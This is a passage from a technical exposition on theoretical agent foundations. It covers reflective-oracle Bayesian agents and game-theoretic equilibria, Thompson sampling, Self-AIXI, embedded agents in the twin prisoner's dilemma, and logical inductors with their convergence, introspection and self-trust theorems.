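To find the best response, the agent needs the value of each action, meaning the expected total of future rewards if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Later rewards count for less, so the agent can estimate values as closely as it likes by planning far enough ahead. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after the first 100 rounds carries less than 0.003% of the total weight. But estimates can't settle which action is better if the two values are exactly equal, so the agent has the oracle compare them, as it did for single decisions. A machine with the oracle can do all of this,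 so the best response belongs to the class.

The best response these machines compute may be random when there is a tie. Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic best response always exists, but that the machines in the class typically cannot compute it.

When agents of this kind play any computable game, each player's environment consists of the game and the other players, and this environment is in the class. Each player's prior therefore gives positive probability to its actual environment, including opponents who reason about that player in the same way.

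### What Bayesian players converge to

The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applied to these agents. Wyeth and colleagues found that it had neither proved this nor constructed the strategy class the theorem requires, and they did both. They also dropped the requirement that players know their opponents are Bayesian, which was considered necessary in the earlier paper.

Their result covers computable games that repeat forever, where each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move. Each player models every opponent with the mixture and responds optimally. For any ε greater than zero, with probability 1 there is a time after which play stays within ε of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. A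 Bayesian player never needs to randomise, so it is surprising that these players do. As in the one-round game, the randomness comes from the oracle.

Early play can be far from equilibrium. A player of rock, paper, scissors who has often seen similar opponents choose rock might reasonably start with paper rather than randomise. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Repeated games usually have many, and the grim-trigger players could end up cooperating or defecting permanently, depending on their priors.

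Earlier theorems had suggested that nothing like this was possible. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that in games such as matching pennies, no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as swapping the names of the actions, produce another strategy in the class.
- Each player always has a nearly optimal response in the class.
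- For each strategy in the class that randomises, there is a deterministic strategy in the class that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.

Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle-based class fails the last condition, called purity. They describe a policy that in round t queries the oracle for the action the t-th machine in the list is more likely to take, then takes the other action. If that machine is deterministic, the policy is certain to differ from it in round t. Every deterministic policy in the class is in the list, so this policy is certain to differ from each of them in some round.

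Purity holds for ordinary programs but may not hold for programs that use a reflective oracle. An ordinary program can estimate the probabilities with which another program randomises, and always take an action whose estimated probability is near or above one half. With a reflective oracle, these estimates can vary between calls in borderline cases, so a program that relies on them isn't deterministic.

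Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different obstacle in 2001. Suppose someone adds a tiny random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to the payoffs in matching pennies. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, and the chance of that is now zero. So neither player randomises and, like the deterministic machines in the one-round game, they cannot both predict each other and act rationally.

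Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real-valued payoffs. They also argue that exact ties do not arise by chance in their setting. The mixture includes machines that sometimes run forever, and the oracle fills in their missing probabilities. This gives the oracle enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two actions exactly equal in value. That answers the theorem for players who share a reflective oracle, but players without one have no such mechanism for producing ties.

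### Dogmatic priors

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues show this with a version of repeated matching pennies in which neither player knows the payoffs, or even that there is an opponent. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails. The switcher always plays heads, so it wins only a third of the rounds. Against the other's routine, the matcher could win every round by always playing heads, and the switcher could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

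Neither player departs from its routine, because each has a dogmatic prior. The prior gives most of its weight to a world that behaves like the real one until the player first departs from the routine, and gives no reward after that. Suppose the switcher gives this world a probability of 99%. If a win is worth 1, the switcher expects at most an average of 0.01 per round from departing, compared with 1/3 from carrying on, so it carries on. The false world and the real one make the same predictions about the routine, so nothing the switcher observes while following it lowers the 99%. Both players can give the truth positive probability and predict what they see more and more accurately, yet never approach an equilibrium.

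Players who know their own payoffs cannot hold this belief. They can still be wrong about how an opponent would react to moves they never make, but Kalai and Lehrer showed that in a repeated game with visible moves, some Nash equilibrium produces the same play as theirs. This is no longer true in general environments. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which each agent considers its policy optimal and never sees anything that contradicts those beliefs.

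### Thompson sampling

Agents can escape dogmatic beliefs by occasionally acting on a hypothesis they consider unlikely. A standard way is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, and then updates and picks again. The switcher above would pick the real world about once in a hundred draws. It would then depart from its routine, find that nothing terrible happens, and drop the false hypothesis.

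The agent has to stay with each choice long enough to carry out a plan. It does so until the total discounted weight of the remaining rewards falls to a small fraction of what it was when the period began. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 1%, that takes 44 rounds. The threshold shrinks over time, so the periods get longer.

Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this over the oracle-based class, then for every ε, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know the game, or that anyone else is playing. Their policies are limit-computable for a suitable choice of oracle. But the players generally don't learn what would happen after histories that never occur, so they may respond poorly to those histories.

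The proof requires prior weights that add up to 1 and that a program can estimate to any accuracy. This rules out Solomonoff's weights, because an attempt to draw a hypothesis with them could fail. Wyeth and colleagues considered letting the oracle fill in each weight separately, but could not tell whether the resulting weights would add up to 1.

The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it compares the agent only with the best that anyone could do from the agent's present position. If the switcher had been right about the danger of departing, it would have lost everything the first time it did so, and it would still have counted as playing a best response from then on.

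### Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own policy

So far, the agents have been uncertain about everyone except themselves. An optimal planner doesn't need to predict its own future actions, because it works out the best ones. But this takes a lot of computation. With two actions per round, an agent planning 20 rounds ahead has to choose among more than a million sequences of actions, even before it allows for different percepts. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its future actions instead of planning them.

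Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One, written ξ, is over environments, and predicts percepts. The other, written ζ, is over policies, and predicts the agent's own actions. After a history h, the agent takes an action a that maximises

V(h, a) = (1 − γ) E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂, … are the future rewards, and γ is the discount factor. The expectation is conditional on the agent taking action a now, with ξ generating all percepts and ζ generating all later actions. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, ζ's predictions of the agent's next actions also depend on a. They note that one equation in the original paper omits this dependence, probably by mistake.

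The agent optimises only its current action, but its predictions of its own behaviour let it plan further ahead. Once ζ has learned that the agent always improves on its expected behaviour by one step, V includes those improvements in future rounds. Choosing the best action according to this V amounts to planning two steps ahead. Once ζ has learned this too, the agent in effect plans three steps ahead, and so on.

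ζ can learn the agent's policy only if the mixture includes that policy. Catt and colleagues assumed this without constructing a class of policies for which it holds. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a class, consisting of all policies that a machine can compute with a given reflective oracle. If ζ is the mixture over this class, it includes Self-AIXI's own policy. The proof is the same as for the optimal planner, and the oracle again settles ties.

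This still does not show that Self-AIXI eventually acts like an optimal planner. The convergence proof also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", and Wyeth and colleagues say that nobody had shown this for any combination of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues state the condition in terms of the gap between the best achievable value and the value the agent expects from its predicted behaviour. The expected gap after the worst possible next action must be less than 1/γ times the expected gap after an action the agent predicts it will take, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the first gap can be at most about 11% larger than the second. Meulemans and colleagues report that Solomonoff mixtures violate the condition. An agent can do without it by planning explicitly for more and more steps as time goes on, but this loses much of the reduction in computation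 that made self-prediction attractive.

### One set of beliefs for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, and it updates the first only on its actions and the second only on its percepts. The embedded Bayesian agents that Meulemans and colleagues proposed in November 2025 instead have a single prior over universes, their term for programs that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. When such an agent acts, it learns something about which universe it is in, and therefore about the other agents in that universe.

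The agent evaluates each action by updating its beliefs about the universe as if it had observed itself taking that action, then predicting its percepts and rewards. This is evidential decision theory. If the prior treats the agent's policy and environment as independent, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Any difference in behaviour comes from correlations in the prior between the policy and the environment.

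The simplest case where this matters is the twin prisoner's dilemma, the earlier dilemma against an exact copy. An agent that knows its opponent is a copy cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues also analyze a repeated version, with the original payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, in which two identical agents don't know they are identical and care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the opponent being a copy, and otherwise assumes the opponent's policy was drawn independently from the same prior.

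Suppose that at some point the agent's probability for a copy is c, and that an unrelated opponent would cooperate with probability q. A copy makes the same move as the agent, so the expected payoffs are

cooperate: 2c + 2q(1 − c)

defect: c + (2q + 1)(1 − c)

Cooperation is better by 2c − 1, whatever q is. The agent therefore cooperates if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

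If α is 0.1, both agents start by defecting. But every round in which their moves match is evidence that they are copies. Suppose an unrelated opponent would defect in each early round with probability one half. After three rounds of mutual defection, c is about 0.47, and after four it is 0.64. Both agents cooperate in the fifth round and in every round after that.

Cooperation doesn't always follow. Some unrelated opponents would defect forever, and however many defections an agent sees, it can't distinguish these opponents from a copy that has defected so far. If these opponents have a total prior weight of 0.2, then c rises above one half only if α is greater than 1/6. With a smaller α, the same two agents defect in every round.

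### Why a simplicity prior correlates similar agents

The case for a large α is based on Occam's razor. Describing a universe with two identical agents takes one agent's program and a short instruction to use it twice, while describing one with two unrelated agents takes two programs. If each program is 1,000 bits long, a Solomonoff prior gives a particular identical pair about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of a particular pair of different programs.

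This does not settle how large α is, because the second agent might have any of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, and their combined weight can be large even though each has a small weight. A program that always defects is also very short, so the same prior favours the policies that keep c low.

Meulemans and colleagues prove a more general result that does not depend on exact copies. They use mutual information, which is zero only if two things are independent, to measure how closely an agent's policy and its environment are related. Under a Solomonoff prior it is always positive, since universes whose parts resemble each other have shorter descriptions. An agent with this prior therefore treats its own actions as some evidence about similar agents. But the mutual information may be very small, and in the example above the evidence has to be strong enough to push c past one half.

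### A predictor for worlds that contain it

These agents also need a grain of truth. Each agent is part of the universe it predicts, so its prior must cover universes whose inhabitants predict with that same prior. Joint AIXI, a related proposal by Wyeth and Hutter, uses a single ordinary Solomonoff mixture for actions and percepts, but its own behaviour falls outside that mixture. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles solve the problem here too, and they offer an alternative called the reflective universal inductor.

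A reflective oracle answers questions about individual machines. The oracle for the reflective universal inductor answers questions about one mixture, ρ, of the form "Is the probability that the next bit is b, given the bits x so far, greater than p?" The mixture is

ρ(x) = Σ w(M) m(x)

where m(x) is the probability that machine M outputs x when it can put such questions about ρ. So ρ depends on how the machines behave, and they depend on the answers about ρ. The paper's existence theorem shows that some ρ is consistent with itself in this way. Universes containing agents that predict with ρ are then among the hypotheses that make up ρ.

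This oracle does not have to assign probabilities to the outputs of machines that run forever. Their missing probability drops out of the mixture, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction. But all agents must share the same prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different ones. Before each bit of output, a machine must also fix, without consulting the oracle, the number of queries it may make. The agents can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

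### Embedded equilibria and actions of very small probability

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth approach a subjective embedded equilibrium when they play a repeated game. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its own conditional beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma is an example. Each agent believes that the other will make the same choice it does, and since both cooperate, neither sees anything to contradict this. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting alone.

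In a subjective equilibrium, agents can hold different beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, they share one distribution over possible universes and use it to judge what would happen if they did something they never do. Agents in a repeated game approach an embedded equilibrium if they all start with the same mixture.

An ordinary Bayesian agent can also learn to cooperate if it doesn't know the rules and its hypotheses include a world that copies its moves. Meulemans and colleagues show that it does so under the same condition on α, where α is now the weight of the copying world. But it then believes that its cooperation causes the other player's, which is false because both move at the same time. The embedded agent believes only that its move is evidence of the other player's move.

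All of this depends on beliefs about actions that the agents hardly ever take. Probabilities conditional on an action are undefined if the action has probability zero, so Meulemans and colleagues assume that the mixture gives every finite history and every next action a positive probability. They call this assumption a grain of uncertainty, and note that adding to the mixture one universe in which everything happens at random guarantees it.

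Giving some probability to a random universe makes the conditional probabilities defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma is almost certain that both will cooperate, and gives the remaining probability η to the random universe. If it defects, it must be in the random universe, where the opponent cooperates half the time, so defection is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Cooperation is worth slightly less than 2, because there is still a small chance that the universe is random and the opponent defects. The agent should therefore defect, however small η is.

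As an agent becomes certain of what it will do, the probability of its other actions can fall to zero. For this case, Meulemans and colleagues define the conditional probabilities as limits over a sequence of beliefs that each satisfy the grain of uncertainty and that approach the agent's actual belief. In their example of cooperation between twins, both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and ε goes to zero. Defection is worth 1 for every positive ε, and so also in the limit, so the agent cooperates.

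But the beliefs with the random universe approach the same certainty of mutual cooperation as η goes to zero, and under those beliefs defection is worth 2. Both sequences of beliefs predict rounds of mutual cooperation almost equally well, so observing such rounds cannot show which value is right.

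## Logical inductors and the market that defines them

The agents in the previous section learn by weighing complete hypotheses about their world, so one of those hypotheses has to be true, and they rely on an oracle that no program can compute exactly. Logical induction needs neither a complete, true hypothesis nor such an oracle. Garrabrant and colleagues define it through a market in which simple programs bet on sentences of logic. A program can improve the prices by finding a single mistake in them, even if it can predict nothing else.

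### Proofs and prices

A *deductive process* is a program that lists proved sentences day by day and never removes any. By day n it has listed a finite set Dₙ. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. If a program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove what it outputs, so the deductive process eventually lists that fact, though this may take an enormous time.

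A *market* is a computable sequence of prices. On day n, each sentence φ has a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%.

The traditional test of a set of probabilities is whether a bookmaker could use them to make a guaranteed profit, known as a Dutch book. Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that this test is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker could win by knowing one theorem that the reasoner doesn't. Logical induction therefore limits both who may bet and what counts as winning.

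### Traders and what they are worth

A *trader* has a strategy for each day, which gives a formula for how many shares to buy of each of finitely many sentences, where a negative number means selling. The formula can use that day's prices and earlier prices, and it must be continuous, meaning that small enough changes in prices change the trades as little as we like. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰ steps.

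A trader can profit without estimating whether a sentence is true. For example, one trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", which are logically equivalent. If φ is 5 cents cheaper, the trader buys 0.05 shares of φ and sells 0.05 shares of "not not φ". The payouts cancel whether φ is true or false, and the trader keeps the price difference on those shares.

We also need a way to value shares in sentences that are still unproved. Define a *world* as an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true. On day 1, some plausible worlds may make "1 + 1 = 2" false, because the process has not yet proved it. In a world W, a trader's net worth after day n is

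Σ Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ))

where the sum runs over all days i up to n and all sentences φ. Tᵢ(φ) is the number of shares bought on day i, and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false.

A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over every day n and every world plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Such a market is a logical inductor.

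Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. From that day on, every share it owns is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day without limit, and it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once the process lists "φ or ψ", the 20 shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

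The lower bound rules out strategies like doubling the stake after every loss, which win only by risking ever larger sums. Because only unbounded profits count, the criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we could set every price on day 23 to zero and the market would still be a logical inductor.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines all efficiently computable traders into one, then finds prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit.

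The algorithm first needs a list of traders. No program can decide in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trade. Every efficiently computable trader appears on the list. The k-th trader joins the market on day k, so the algorithm runs only finitely many traders each day.

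Next, the algorithm gives each trader a budget, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel out another's profits. A trader with a budget of b dollars can never be worth less than −b dollars in any plausible world. Suppose a trader with a $3 budget has already lost $2 in some plausible world, and its next trade could lose another $4 there. It has only $1 left in that world, so the algorithm shrinks the whole trade to a quarter of its size, or less if another world requires it. The budget a trader needs isn't known in advance, so the algorithm includes a version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so a version with a large enough budget makes the same trades.

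The combined trader adds up the trades of all these versions, giving the k-th trader with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. Since each version can lose at most b dollars, the combined trader can lose at most

Σ b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ = 2 dollars

where the sum runs over all k and b from 1 upwards.

The algorithm then has to find the day's prices. The combined trader's strategy determines how many shares of each sentence it would buy or sell at any given prices. One rule for adjusting the prices raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so its trades can't make a profit in any world.

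These prices may not be fractions that a program can write down, so the algorithm tries sets of fractions one after another. It stops at the first set for which the day's trade gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in every world. Such a set exists because the strategy is continuous, and the algorithm can check each set because the strategy involves only finitely many sentences. Over all days, the combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

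All the other versions together can lose at most $2, so no single version can contribute more than $3 to the combined trader's worth. Before weighting, the k-th trader with budget b can therefore gain at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. Since this limit is finite for every trader and budget, no trader exploits the market. But for the 20th trader with a budget of $10, the limit is about $3.2 billion, so the market's prices may stay wrong for a long time before they have to change.

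### Why trades must be continuous

If traders could switch abruptly between buying and selling, one could buy a share whenever the price is below 60 cents and sell one otherwise. The rule for adjusting prices would then raise any price below 60 cents and lower any other price, so no price would stay the same.

This trader could always win by betting each day on a sentence that is true exactly if its price that day is below 60 cents. If the price is below 60 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader has bought a share for less than it is worth. If the price is 60 cents or more, the sentence is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share. If it managed its budget carefully enough, the trader could exploit any market, so logical inductors would not exist.

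A continuous trader has to change from buying to selling gradually, as Oscar Cunningham explains in a comment on Yuan's post. For example, it might buy one share at 59 cents, sell one at 61, and trade proportionally less in between, with no trade at exactly 60. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as giving traders access to prices with only finite precision. Continuity allows a fixed point to exist here, as random answers do for a reflective oracle.

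### A full proof: exclusive sentences come to sum to 1

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For each input n, take the three sentences "The program outputs 0 on input n", "The program outputs 1 on input n" and "The program outputs 2 on input n". For each n, the axioms prove that exactly one is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of the three prices on day n converges to 1 as n grows, whether or not anyone has had time to run the program.

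If the prices are 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20. It will eventually owe exactly $1, for a profit of 20 cents. But until the deductive process shows that exactly one of the sentences is true, all three may be true in some plausible world, where the trader would owe $3. If it sold a set every day, these possible losses could grow without bound, so the trader has to limit how many unsettled sets it has at once.

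Suppose, for contradiction, that sₙ exceeds 1 + ε on infinitely many days, for some fixed fraction ε greater than zero. On day n, our trader sells wₙ shares of each of the three sentences, where

wₙ = βₙ × c(sₙ)

The function c makes the trade continuous. It is 0 for sums up to 1 + ε/2, then rises linearly to 1 at 1 + ε and stays there. The budget βₙ is 1 minus the total number of sets the trader sold on earlier days that are still open. A set stays open until the trader has checked that the sentences listed so far imply that exactly one of its three sentences is true. This check may be slow, so the trader limits the time it spends checking each day, but every set eventually passes.

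The trader's worth has a lower bound because it never has more than one full set open in total. It sold each set for more than $1 and can owe at most $3, so its open sets can lose less than $2. Each closed set was sold for at least 1 + ε/2 dollars and costs exactly $1 in every plausible world, so it makes a profit of at least ε/2. In every plausible world, the trader is therefore worth at least

−2 + (ε/2) × (the total number of closed sets)

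This total grows without limit. If it did not, the trader would sell only a finite number of sets over all time, because at most one is open at any moment. Sales from some day onwards would then total less than half a set. Once every set sold before that day had closed, βₙ would always be above one half. But sₙ would exceed 1 + ε again on some later day, and the trader would then sell βₙ sets, contradicting the bound of half a set on remaining sales.

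The trader therefore exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor. So sₙ exceeds 1 + ε on only finitely many days. By the same argument with a trader that buys sets instead of selling them, sₙ falls below 1 − ε on only finitely many days. Since ε can be as small as we like, sₙ converges to 1.

The proof doesn't determine the individual prices, which might be 50, 40 and 10 cents, or a third of a dollar each. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the result to any linear relationship that a program can list efficiently. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the prices in each group come to total $3.

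### Prices in the limit

The price of each sentence converges, because if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits form a coherent probability distribution in which theorems have probability 1 and disprovable sentences have probability 0.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. The price can't fall to zero, because a trader could then exploit the market by buying one share when the price reaches 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but it would keep collecting shares, so its worth would have no upper bound in the worlds where the sentence is true. These worlds always remain plausible, so this counts as exploitation even though nobody ever proves the sentence.

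### Provability induction

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties people have wanted from a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and showed that ten more follow. One of the ten is *provability induction*. If a program can efficiently list sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that are all theorems, then Pₙ(φₙ) converges to 1.

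For example, let φₙ be the sentence "The slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". The deductive process may need until day 2ⁿ to prove φₙ, but the market eventually prices each φₙ close to $1 by day n. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these sentences at a discount and wait for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. But if the axioms cannot prove that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on *every* input, the price of that general statement stays below $1 even in the limit.

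The result also applies to programs that never halt, even if the axioms cannot prove this. Given an efficient list of such programs, the price on day n of the sentence "the n-th program halts within 2ⁿ steps" converges to zero, because simulating those steps yields a refutation from the axioms. The same is true for any other computable time limit.

Provability induction applies to lists of sentences and does not determine when the prices must be close to right. The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's post, objected that there seemed to be little here about how a mathematician reaches a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture, often by analogy with another field. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-inventor of logical induction, replied that the market does learn from some analogies. If a program can efficiently list two sequences of hard sentences whose truth values usually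 match, the market will use the prices of one sequence to price the other. Mike Shulman, another commenter, found this interesting but doubted that many mathematical analogies take this form.

### Hard digits and pseudorandom frequencies

Many sentences follow no pattern that an efficient trader can find. A sequence of sentences φₙ is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if, in the long run, a share p of the sentences is true, both in the whole sequence and in any infinite subsequence that a program can efficiently pick out using the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the axioms eventually settle each sentence in such a sequence, Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p. If the price were repeatedly below p by some fixed margin, a trader could buy at those times and make a profit on average.

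The market comes to price "This digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents for digits that are hard to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues use digits whose positions are given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, because a trader can calculate the n-th digit in time polynomial in n. They have to assume that no efficient method predicts the digits they use. Once the deductive process settles a digit, the price of its sentence moves to $0 or $1.

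### Calibration and feedback

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements it considers 80% likely are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is calibrated in the long run if the share of these statements that are true converges. If the share doesn't converge, it still comes close to 80% repeatedly, but may be far from it in between.

For example, take a sequence of sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group has its own hard-to-compute digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents. But if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences up to the end of that group are true. If the next 10,000 are false, the share falls to 10% or less. At both points the share is far from the 50% that the prices imply, although no efficient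 trader could have done better.

The market does better if it gets feedback in time. The theorem on *unbiasedness from feedback* concerns days on which an efficient program can work out whether earlier predictions were right before the next one is due. Each day i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the prices, and days without timely feedback get a weight of zero. Let Tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. As n grows, the weighted average error

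Σ wᵢ (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − Tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

converges to zero, where both sums run over the days up to n.

Suppose checking the sentence for day n takes 2ⁿ steps, and consider only days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each number is 2 to the power of the one before. A program can then check each prediction by the time the next is due. If 70% of these sentences are true in the long run, their average price converges to 70 cents.

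The theorem requires the weights to add up to infinity. If an event occurs on only finitely many days, or the weights shrink so fast that their total stays finite, the theorem gives no guarantee about the accuracy of the prices on those days.

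## What a logical inductor believes about itself

A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so the sentences it prices include ones about its own prices, such as "On day 100, the price of φ is above 0.7". The axioms eventually prove or refute every such sentence, because running the algorithm settles it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor learns about its own prices without waiting for these proofs.

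### Knowing its own prices

Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem *introspection*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of their paper, calls it self-knowledge. It does not guarantee that the market is right about any particular price on any particular day. It concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can efficiently list. For each one, let ψₙ be the sentence "On day n, the price of φₙ is between aₙ and bₙ". Choose any margins δₙ that shrink to zero and that a program can efficiently compute. There are then errors εₙ, which also shrink to zero, such that on every day n:

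- If the price of φₙ is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the price of ψₙ is above 1 − εₙ.
- If the price of φₙ is at most aₙ − δₙ or at least bₙ + δₙ, the price of ψₙ is below εₙ.

Suppose the bounds are 60 and 70 cents and the margin is 1 cent. Then ψₙ costs nearly $1 if φₙ costs 65 cents, and almost nothing if φₙ costs 75 cents. If φₙ costs 60.5 cents, the theorem guarantees nothing about the price of ψₙ, because 60.5 is within 1 cent of the lower bound.

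The market can accurately price claims about day n's prices on day n itself, even though proving those claims may take far longer. A trader's formula takes the day's prices as input, so the trader doesn't have to calculate them. If φₙ costs 65 cents and ψₙ only 80, a trader can buy ψₙ and wait for the proof. The algorithm sets all of a day's prices together so that such trades gain almost nothing, which forces the two prices to be consistent. The margin is necessary because trades must vary continuously with prices, so a trader has to phase in its purchases near the edges of the range. The theorem does not give a rate at which the errors shrink.

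The market can also estimate quantities, including its own prices. Its expectation on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1 is the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on. If the market assigns probability 1 to X being 0.6 on day 4, the four prices are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the expectation is 0.75. By day 1,000, the rounding error is at most a thousandth. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the gap between the price of φₙ on day n and the market's expectation of that price shrinks to zero.

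### A sentence about its own price

A sentence can also refer to its own price. For each n, the diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what quining does for programs, provides a sentence χₙ that is equivalent to "On day n, the price of χₙ is below 0.5". Like the program that does the opposite of what a predictor predicts, χₙ is false if its price is high and true if its price is low.

By the *paradox resistance* theorem, the price of χₙ on day n converges to 0.5. To see why, suppose the price is 0.4 or less on infinitely many days. χₙ is true on those days, so a trader can pay at most 40 cents for a share that will turn out to be worth $1. If the price is instead 0.6 or more on infinitely many days, χₙ is false on those days, so a trader can sell a share for at least 60 cents and never owe anything. Either way, the trader makes at least 60 cents per share. If it waits for each bet to settle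 before making the next, its possible losses stay bounded while its profits grow without limit, so it exploits the market. The same argument works for any fixed distance from 0.5.

The price on day n is still a definite number, so χₙ is either true or false. If the price is 0.49999, χₙ is true, and a share is worth about twice what it costs. Traders can't reliably profit from such small differences from 0.5, because a continuous strategy hardly trades at prices where it switches from buying to selling, and the market can set its price there. A contradiction would arise only if the price of χₙ had to be near 1 whenever χₙ is true and near 0 whenever it is false. Introspection guarantees this only when the price is further from 0.5 than the margin, and the price eventually stays closer than that. The price moves to $0 or $1 once the deductive process has settled χₙ, but this doesn't change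 whether χₙ is true, because χₙ is only about the price on day n.

A reflective oracle avoids the same contradiction by answering at random with exactly even odds. A logical inductor is deterministic and its price only approaches one half, but no efficient trader can predict whether the price will be above or below that value.

The theorem holds for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. If the sentence for day n is "My price today is below 80 cents", its price converges to 80 cents as n grows. The price then looks 80% likely, to an efficient trader, to end up just below 80 cents.

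*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* illustrates this with a friend who can read your beliefs with a brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability is above 80%, which would make it false. If you become confident that it is false, your probability is below 80%, which would make it true. Your best course is to stay so close to 80% that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

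### Trusting later prices

A reasoner that is still thinking about a problem should expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove two results of this kind, both comparing the probability a logical inductor assigns to φₙ on day n with the probability it assigns to φₙ on some much later day, such as day 2ⁿ.

The first result is that today's price approaches today's expectation of the later price. If the market assigns equal probabilities to φₙ costing 90 cents and 30 cents on day 2ⁿ, then φₙ should cost about 60 cents today. If sentences like this were regularly cheaper, a trader could buy them now and sell them later at a profit.

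The *self-trust* theorem says roughly that if the later price will be above p, the price of φₙ today, given that fact, is at least p. The exact statement replaces "above p" with a weight w. The weight is 0 if the later price is p or less, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 when the later price is p + δ, for some small δ. Write Eₙ for the market's expectation on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

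Eₙ(φₙ × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w)

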